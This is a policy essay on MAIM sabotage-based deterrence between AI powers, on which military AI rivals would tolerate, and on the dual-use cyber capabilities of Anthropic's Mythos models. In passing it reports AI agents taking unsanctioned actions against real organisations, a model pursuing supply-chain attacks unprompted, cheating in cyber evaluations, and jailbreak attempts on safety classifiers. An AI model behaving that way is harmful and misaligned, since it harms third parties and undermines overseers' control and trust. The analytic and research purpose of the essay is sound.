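# Defensive Cyber and Military AI as Tolerated Activity Between Rival Powers

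## Deterring AI projects, and why some military AI would have to be tolerated

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed form of deterrence between rival states. Each state would avoid starting any AI project that looked like an attempt to gain lasting control over its rivals, because it would expect them to sabotage the project. The name and the idea come from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. They worry chiefly about a single government controlling superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

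Every major power already uses AI to guard its networks, gather intelligence and fight, and none is likely to stop because a rival objects. A state that threatened to sabotage all of this would be threatening everyone all the time, and would invite the same treatment. So the threat has to be limited to strategic AI bids, meaning AI efforts that could give one state lasting control over its rivals, whether or not that is their stated aim. Rivals would have to tolerate the rest, including much military AI that they dislike.

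### Why a rival would sabotage an AI project

A state that gets far ahead in AI could use its system against everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that both possibilities give rivals a motive to sabotage the project, and to do so early. Promises of good behaviour do little to remove that motive. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, remark that Russia would not be reassured if the United States said its superintelligence was for peaceful purposes. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, argues that such promises carry little weight because the outside pressures that normally hold governments to their word stop working once a state has an unbeatable advantage.

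American and Chinese developers are probably only months apart, so one objection is that no state is far enough ahead for any of this to matter. MAIM's proponents reply that "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors, could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times, with the copies working around the clock on the next generation. Even if this only sped up research tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. Intelligence recursion is also the most likely way to lose control, because it leaves humans little time to check what the AI systems are building.

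Sabotage has to be feasible as well as tempting. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that for now it is: the data centres that train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) are too big and too hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. The 2025 paper arranges the options as an escalation ladder, from mild to severe:

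- espionage, to learn what a rival is building and where
- covert sabotage, by insiders who tamper with a model or hackers who quietly spoil its training
- overt cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling or its power supply
- physical attacks on data centres, which the authors think are probably unnecessary
- wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI

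The lower rungs of the escalation ladder let a state show alarm while the other side can still back down. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss the ladder openly in advance, so that nobody mistakes a sabotaged training run for the start of a war.

The acronym MAIM plays on Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on pre-emption, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the saboteur need not be identifiable, because a developer who expects sabotage from someone has a reason to hold back.

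Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that deterrence would work if the United States were the leader in AI. The estimate multiplies rough probabilities for three steps. First, China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone gets superintelligence (about 70%). Given that, China attacks American AI projects hard enough to delay them by at least six months (60%). Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%). These are one analyst's judgements, and the result is sensitive to each of them, but they show that deterrence can be more likely to fail than succeed even when each step seems convincing.

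As of December 2026, no state has adopted MAIM as declared policy. The abstract of the 2025 paper presents MAIM as a description of where the AI powers already stand, but the short version in TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, predicts that it "will become the default regime". An appendix to the paper says that it is not advocating attacks. The nearest thing to public operational planning is still a think tank's suggestion. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, recommends that American officials run an exercise on when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level across most tasks. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported this under a headline about bombing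 Chinese data centres. Deterrence requires a threat to act, and an exercise to find out whether and when to act falls well short of one.

Other strategists would rather not depend on sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, propose deterring AI-fuelled conflict by making the United States' AI ecosystem more resilient.

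### Weapons to adopt and weapons to fear

*Superintelligence Strategy* covers competitiveness as well as deterrence. To stay competitive, Hendrycks and colleagues say, states should field AI-enabled weapons, above all drones, and build AI into command and control (the systems commanders use to follow a battle and give orders) and into offensive cyber operations. In their view, a country that refused to adopt military AI would fall behind those that adopted it.

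The same paper also lists the military breakthroughs that would make a rival's AI intolerable. It calls these "superweapons" and groups them by their effect on nuclear deterrence.

Some AI projects would bring "subnuclear dominance", a sweeping advantage that leaves the enemy's nuclear weapons in working order. Cyberweapons that could suddenly wreck a country's critical infrastructure are the main example, and next-generation drones are another. A state facing such weapons could lose any conventional war and would have only its nuclear arsenal to fall back on.

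Others would create a "strategic monopoly" by taking away that last resort. A nuclear power feels safe when it has a secure second strike, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. AI that made the oceans transparent would expose the submarines on which much of that safety depends. AI that tracked mobile missile launchers would expose forces on land, and a sufficiently good missile defence would stop the missiles fired by whatever survived, so a side with all three could attack without fear of retaliation.

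Experts disagree about whether a strategic monopoly is attainable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat the methods for gaining one, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Their more important point for toleration is that even an unfounded fear of a first strike can make governments quick to attack in a crisis. By the same logic, a rival might sabotage a tracking system even if it was wrong about what the system could do.

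The two lists overlap. The paper recommends adopting AI for cyber offence, but it also includes cyberweapons and drones among the things that justify sabotage. Navies and air forces have worked on submarine detection and missile defence for decades and will use AI for both as a matter of course. A reader in Beijing who took the paper as a guide to American thinking would find advice to build AI weapons and, a few pages away, grounds for China to attack the programmes that build them.

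One way to reconcile the lists is to say that they differ in degree. A drone that finds its own target is a weapon, while a drone force that nothing can stop is a superweapon. Similarly, breaking into one network is espionage, but being able to shut down a whole country goes beyond espionage. This is surely the intended reading, since the paper refers to comprehensive destruction and overwhelming advantage. But degree is the hardest thing for a rival to judge from outside, and a series of unremarkable improvements can turn a good weapon into an overwhelming one.

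The other approach is to deter the AI research that could rapidly produce new weapons, rather than the weapons themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja move in this direction when they write that any specific superweapon matters less than the ability to invent and field new ones faster than everyone else. A rival could then tolerate most of what armies do with AI today. This approach is simpler, but it overlooks narrow systems that could threaten a rival. A navy might learn to track submarines with a system that has no part in AI research, and the state whose submarines it tracked would hardly care how the system was developed.

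Hendrycks and colleagues discuss how to tell destabilizing projects from acceptable use in one short passage. They reason that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand transparency, including inspections. A state could then decide whether an attack was justified without relying on spies alone, and could spare data centres that merely run consumer-facing AI services. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to observe.

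Consumer services are the only worked example, and they are the easy case because no government would risk war over them. The passage gives no guidance on a defence ministry's model for finding software flaws, or on a data centre that serves office workers and military planners from the same chips. An appendix to the paper names three "critical capabilities" that call for special care: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. States are supposed to be building the first of these, so the overlap recurs here.

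### The dispute over red lines

A threat deters only if the other side has some idea of what would trigger it. Strategists call that trigger a red line, and the sharpest criticism of MAIM, set out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), is that it lacks a usable one. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI, so it does not object to the aim of stopping dangerous projects. *Refining MAIM* tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three of them concern red lines: nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the line, the deterring state can monitor it, and that state can communicate it clearly.

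MIRI objects that drawing the line at automated AI research would be too late. The step from an acceptable use, such as AI that writes software on its own, to a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal might be very short, so a rival would have to notice it and respond almost at once. A developer could also advance by "salami slicing", taking steps toward the forbidden act that are each too small to justify an attack. AI research lends itself to this because each new model speeds up researchers a little more than the last. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such a feedback loop are arguably already visible in coding agents' role in AI engineering.

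Monitoring is harder still. General-purpose models improve at many tasks at once, so a company that only wants a better programmer will probably also get a better AI researcher and a better hacker. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they can improve a model after training with further tuning or added tools. A foreign intelligence service has to follow all this from a distance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on states seeing one another's progress, and that the proposal understates how hard it is to do this reliably.

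MIRI also finds the passage on inspections circular. A state can't credibly threaten a project unless it can see when the project crosses the line, which requires inspections, but it needs a credible threat to get those inspections. To get around this, it would have to threaten something else, perhaps assets unrelated to dangerous AI, and states tend to resist such blackmail. Inspections of military projects would be even harder to get, since a cyber command has far better reasons than a chatbot company to keep foreign inspectors out.

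Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that MAIM does have a red line. If a huge fleet of AIs is engineering the next generation with no humans involved, they write, "disruption would clearly be warranted". They say most projections have such a recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said how destructive, and nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. The law similarly relies on imprecise words like "reasonable". Where talk fails, a rival can learn from the first acts of sabotage that it has gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja concede, however, that a threat to act upon "AGI" would be too empty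 to shape anyone's behaviour.

The power grid example is a good one, but it supports the argument less than intended. Although the threshold there is vague, everybody knows when the lights go out, whereas a recursion inside a data centre could run for weeks looking like any other heavy use of chips. Researchers in the field share some of this doubt. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous research are a sound idea, and even supporters thought they would be hard to apply. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

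A vague threat against military AI also affects projects that the threatening state would tolerate, a problem that the exchange between MIRI and MAIM's defenders leaves aside. A government unsure whether the threat covers its network-defence programme may drop the programme or, more probably, will hide and harden it, which makes it look more like a bid for dominance. If states then use early sabotage to show which projects they won't tolerate, some of the first targets will be projects that nobody needed to fear.

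MIRI's own remedy is to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which are easier to monitor through satellites and trade records. MIRI acknowledges in general terms that this would mean losing or delaying other benefits of advanced AI. It would also restrict large military systems. A line at intelligence recursion would be hard to monitor, but it would permit nearly all present military AI, since software that steers a drone or spots an intruder does not design its successor.

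### Three reasons for leaving a project alone

Tolerated activity here means AI work that a rival could oppose by threat or sabotage but does not. A rival can tolerate a project while spying on it or complaining loudly about it, as long as the complaint carries no threat. The definition depends on the rival's behavior, whatever its motive, and there are three possible reasons for a rival to tolerate a project.

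The rival may accept the activity because it regards the work as legitimate, or because it does the same work and wants to continue undisturbed. This acceptance can be tacit. Delaney observes that states already treat cyberattacks on one another as normal, while physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects remain far outside current norms.

A state may tolerate a rival's activity out of indifference, because it does not think the activity is worth a confrontation. This might explain China's restraint toward American AI companies. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and Delaney notes that more of the influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that does not expect superintelligence has little reason to sabotage a rival's efforts to build it.

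Alternatively, the rival may have no useful response, because it cannot find the project to sabotage it, cannot damage it enough, or cannot bear the retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) raises the possibility that cyberattacks and sabotage would not do enough damage to the projects that matter most. MIRI adds that developers who discover tampering can go back to an earlier saved version of the model. It also notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11% of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence that MIRI cites, American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the work but never stopped it.

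How long tolerance lasts depends on the reason for it. Acceptance can last through a good deal of technical progress, as long as both sides keep benefiting. Indifference ends when the rival changes its mind about the stakes, which could happen after one alarming demonstration. Inability to stop the activity ends when the rival acquires better tools, which AI may well provide.

The three look alike from outside. MIRI asks why nobody has yet observed threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, beyond export controls, and leaves the question for later research. Part of the answer may be that covert sabotage is meant to go unnoticed. Even if none is happening, its absence is evidence of acceptance only if other evidence supports that reading, such as a signed agreement, a matching programme on the other side, or a protest that a government could have backed up but chose not to.

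## Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing: why strong cyber defence needs attack-grade skill

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model whose value to defenders came largely from skills that attackers also want. It turned out to be unusually good at finding flaws in software and at building exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw to break in. Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. This overlap between defensive and offensive skill complicates what ought to be the easiest military use of AI for a rival to accept, since repairing servers threatens nobody and every government needs to do it.

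Instead the company started a programme that gave the model to organisations with important software to protect, so that they could fix flaws in that software before others had similar models. The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries joined, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

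If good defence needs the same capability as sophisticated cyberattack, a rival cannot accept one and forbid the other based only on what a model can do.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

Defenders find a flaw, show that someone could exploit it, rank it against other flaws, write a fix and get it installed. Attackers also need to find, exploit and rank flaws, but writing and installing fixes is mostly defenders' work.

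To find a flaw, a person or a model reads the code, guesses where the programmer made a mistake and tests the guess on the running program. The method is the same whether the searcher plans to fix the flaw or exploit it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to search for flaws. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave Mythos Preview a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. A criminal gang could follow the same procedure without reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers.

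Defence and attack come closest to diverging at the second step. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw exists and can be triggered, from an exploit that an attacker could use to do harm. A maintainer can often write a fix from a proof of concept alone, so much defensive work could stop there. But defenders also want to know whether a flaw can be exploited despite the other protections around it, and the surest way to find out is to try. They also hire people to attack their own networks, a practice called penetration testing, which Anthropic lists among the defensive uses of Mythos Preview.

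Ranking flaws by severity requires judging what an attacker could do with each one, and attackers make the same judgement when choosing where to focus. Carlini and colleagues found that professional reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the first 198 reports they checked. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported weaker results from a larger sample. Of 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical, reviewers found 90.6% to be real but put only 62.4% in those two categories.

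Writing the fix means understanding the flaw and then changing the program without breaking anything else. Making that change is ordinary programming, which an attacker has little use for. Installing the fix is more a matter of organisation, and delays help attackers. Somebody has to test the new version, schedule a restart and remind the people who keep postponing the update.

### What Anthropic tested in April

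In the most quoted result, Anthropic's researchers tested whether models could turn known flaws in the web browser Firefox into working exploits. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs web pages' JavaScript code, and Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had already fixed them in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got part of the way in another 29. These figures count successful attempts, not different ways into Firefox. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain a hijacked page, so an attacker would have had more to do in practice.

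A broader test covered about a thousand open-source projects. The researchers ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points, places where a program takes in outside data, and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale from a basic crash to full control of the program. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached level three once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten targets, all fully patched, so installing updates would not have protected their owners.

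The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it remotely. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. Because the flaw allowed a crash rather than a takeover, the case is stronger evidence of the model's skill at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It also suggests that earlier human experts had missed many flaws even in carefully reviewed code.

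For toleration, how the model acquired these skills matters more than any of its scores. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have them, and that they were a by-product of making the model better at programming, reasoning and working on its own. The improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. A developer therefore can't get a "defence-only" model just by leaving out attack training, and a rival can't assume that a developer with no cyberweapons programme has no model capable of attack.

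A developer might still be able to remove the skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of biological models was an effective and selective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. Cyber skill looks harder to filter out because it draws on the ability to read and reason about code, which defenders are paying for.

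Opus 4.6 was much better at defence than at attack. It found serious flaws almost everywhere Anthropic's researchers looked, but almost never produced an exploit by itself. In March 2026 Anthropic still described it as far better at identifying and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Nobody had designed this gap, and the next model, Mythos Preview, closed most of it a month later.

### Evaluations by others

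The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks the press accepted Anthropic's story uncritically. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) calls it "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objects to Anthropic's refusal to release details. He has a point about finding flaws, given how well Opus 4.6 already did, but Mythos did much better than other models in tests of exploiting them. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built one such test, ExploitBench, from 41 fixed flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process on 21 of them, while no other model did so on any in the same set-up. On ExploitGym, a larger university-led test with 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 within two hours,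 compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview soon had a competitor in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks that spring, ahead of Mythos Preview's 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks, including "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished this simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

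These are small, undefended networks, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would perform against a well-guarded military system. It is clearer that models are improving. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

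In its summer and autumn work, AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes raw scores harder to interpret. A joint assessment with its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber. Other recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller lag than in most of 2025.

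AISI has also begun to study attacks that AI models start without being told to. On 28 July 2026, its staff noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes AI agents taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, in a test that deliberately ran with open internet access and some safety filters off. In a later post, AISI reported that Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others rely on. In simulations published in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did the same kind of thing more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A government could assign such a model to defence in good faith and still have to explain an intrusion to the country that suffered it.

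### The patch gap

A fix protects only the machines that have installed it. The time between a fix's release and its installation is called the patch gap. During this gap the fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what was wrong. This used to take scarce experts days or weeks. The WannaCry worm of 2017 appeared 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix.

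*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports how far AI shortens this work. (An "N-day" is a flaw that is already public but not yet fixed everywhere.) The researchers gave several of Anthropic's models 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, along with the versions from before and after each fix. The models had no internet access. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the flaws. The first took just under an hour and all eight took about twelve hours. Opus 4.8, a publicly available model tested with its safeguards off, built two.

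Firefox is close to the best case for defenders because it updates itself. But its fixes appear in public source code before users receive them, with a median delay of 19 days for the fixes in this study. Mozilla has since started releasing small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

The researchers then tried Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. Given 21 fixes to the core of the operating system, Mythos Preview produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. They cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. No other model in the study produced any. Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that, on this schedule, the model would have finished all eight exploits before any of those devices received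 the update.

Microsoft had marked 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and built a full exploit for one. Microsoft's ratings assume a human attacker with limited patience, so defenders who use them to prioritise fixes may now leave some flaws unpatched for too long.

An attacker with a working exploit still has to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who already has an account on the machine. But the study should change how a rival judges a large defensive programme, because more repairs mean more published fixes, and capable attackers can use each fix to find the flaw on machines that have not installed it. Industrial control systems and medical devices are the slowest to be updated. A purely defensive effort in the United States could therefore leave networks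 that are slow to update more exposed for a while, in China as well as in the United States.

### What got repaired

In Project Glasswing's first month, its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that Mozilla's trial of the model led to 271 repairs in Firefox 150, more than ten times the number of flaws Opus 4.6 had helped Mozilla find in Firefox 148. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. These organisations were working on their own code and had their own staff to check and deploy the repairs.

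Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, have moved more slowly. Openwall (2026) recorded that, as of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to such projects and knew of 97 patches. On 2 November Anthropic (2026) put the totals at 5,087 reported and 629 patched, which raised the share with a known patch from 6% to 12%. Schneier's complaint in the summer that almost nothing had been patched was fair for open-source code, but less so for a company like Mozilla. Part of the shortfall arises because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and because Anthropic misses some fixes that projects release without an announcement. The rest is due to overwork, as several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity and some asked it to slow down.

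Rivals also gain from these repairs, which gives Beijing a good reason to accept this kind of work. Linux and OpenBSD run in Chinese data centres as well as American ones, and published fixes are free to everyone.

The backlog gives Beijing a reason for unease. By November Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Roughly 28,000 had gone neither to the firms nor directly to maintainers. Anthropic treats these as flaws to be repaired, but an intelligence service with the same list could search it for ways to break into systems.

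As a partial check for outsiders, Anthropic publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that anyone can later compare the full report with the fingerprint. The comparison can show that the company has not since altered the finding, but not that it entered every finding in the ledger, which a suspicious government would most want to know.

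### Building defence without the attacker's skill

Some defensive work looks much easier to separate from attack. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source software with no human help. By DARPA's count, the finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. To show that a flaw was real, a system had to supply an input that triggered it, but did not have to take control of anything. The contest is good evidence that automated defence can achieve a lot without building exploits.

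The contest is weaker evidence for a separate defensive capability. The teams combined conventional testing tools with general language models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The software around the models and the rules of the contest made these systems defensive. The finalists released their systems as open source, so someone could take the part that finds flaws and leave out the part that repairs them. The contest also skipped the slowest stage of real defence, which involves persuading overworked maintainers to accept fixes and restarting equipment, such as hospital machines, to install them.

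Rewriting old software in a memory-safe language such as Rust is closer to purely defensive work. Nobody has to write an exploit to do it, and the finished program is no use as a weapon. These languages prevent many common mistakes in how programs handle memory, and Xiao and colleagues recommend them as a more lasting answer than faster patching. But some memory flaws remain possible, because code that deals directly with hardware sometimes has to bypass the language's protections. Mythos Preview found such a flaw in a memory-safe program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, though it could not turn the flaw into a working exploit. Memory safety also doesn't prevent logic errors. Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify a genuine bank website.

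Engineers can go further by writing down exactly what a program should do and then proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that the code does it. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core that researchers in Australia proved correct in 2009. It had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, yet the proof took around 20 person-years, so for decades the method suited only small and very important programs. Capable AI models should greatly reduce that work. However, a proof covers only what the engineers thought to specify, and a failed attempt can show where a flaw is.

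A rival could accept the products of rewriting and proof without worrying about how their owner might use them. The model that did the work could still worry a rival, because it needs strong general skill in code and reasoning, and Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits emerged from that same general skill.

Under MAIM, even defence perfectly separated from offence would have strategic effects. If a state repaired its software well enough to keep hackers away from its training runs, it would weaken the threat meant to restrain it, and its rivals would have to attack physically or acquiesce. Missile defence raised a similar worry during the Cold War. This is no reason to leave hospitals and power grids unprotected, but defensive work can still harm a rival's interests.

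### Sorting the users

Anthropic has responded by controlling who can use the skill, and for what. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. Anthropic states that they are the same underlying model, so Fable still has the skill beneath its safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests to Fable about hacking and pass them to a weaker model. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive tasks when nobody tried to evade them. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would get round the safeguards in general, and found none, although AISI made progress towards one in a short trial.

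A second method restricts the model's output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and give the customer only a list of flaws or a suggested patch, with no way to ask for an exploit. This comes closer than any other access control to separating defence from attack. It largely succeeds for the customer, but the operator still has the model's full capabilities, including those useful for attack.

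Since October 2026 applicants have had three levels of access to choose from, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out as follows.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, building exploits and offensive tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
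| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Every tier forbids extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. The lowest tier also distinguishes between showing that a flaw is real and exploiting it, so the programme's limits depend partly on the type of work. But the same models serve all three tiers, and the top tier covers the kind of target whose sudden collapse Hendrycks and colleagues would count as grounds for sabotage. At that level, the work is defensive because the system's owner has permitted it, and a foreign government cannot observe that permission from the model's behaviour.

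Somebody also has to decide who counts as a defender. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as a new centre of power because they make that decision. The American government also has a say, because it reviews every application for the top tier with Anthropic. On 12 June the White House barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported. The company later restored access. For those weeks the government's rule was based on nationality rather than purpose, so it barred a Polish hospital's security team as well as a Chinese military hacker.

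In October Anthropic published its reasons for turning applicants away. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and it considers "the risk that access could be compelled" (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Officials in Beijing can apply the same criteria to Anthropic, an American company whose model the National Security Agency has used.

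## The same model at the NSA, and how Beijing read it

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence and protects the American military's most sensitive systems. It was using Mythos Preview by the middle of April 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic announced the model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend themselves and does no spying abroad, had to wait until June. The NSA's earlier access would not have reassured anyone in Beijing who judged the model by its users.

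### Which agency had the model, and when

Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) broke the news of the NSA's access on 19 April. Axios had two sources but could not establish what the agency was doing with the model. Most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was therefore using a supplier it had blacklisted over a contract dispute and was calling a security risk in court. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model but the agency did not have it. The administration had spent the previous year cutting CISA's capacity.

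The Pentagon openly wanted AI for attack as well as defence. That same month its senior official for cyber policy, Sutton (2026), told a House committee that the United States should use AI to its full potential "across the range of cyber operations", and that first movers would gain an advantage over fast followers.

In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations". About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to guide its use of the model and adapt the model to particular tasks. One person close to the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. TechSpot reported that it was unclear whether the NSA had used Mythos in live operations or whether the engineers were helping with any. The agency would neither confirm nor deny the story. According to Tom's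 Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the reasoning behind the arrangement was that America's adversaries would surely use such models too, so the United States needed an early lead.

CISA got full access only about a week after that, around 10 June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. The White House had not yet told the agency how it could use the model. By July, anonymous sources cited by CPO Magazine were saying a CISA team had scanned government-maintained code and found a "large number" of vulnerabilities.

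The export controls of 12 June led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. The Commerce Secretary's letter to Anthropic cited the risk that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters account relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). The controls were not a response to the NSA's hacking, but as a side effect some of the agency's analysts lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The agency may have kept earlier versions under older arrangements. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

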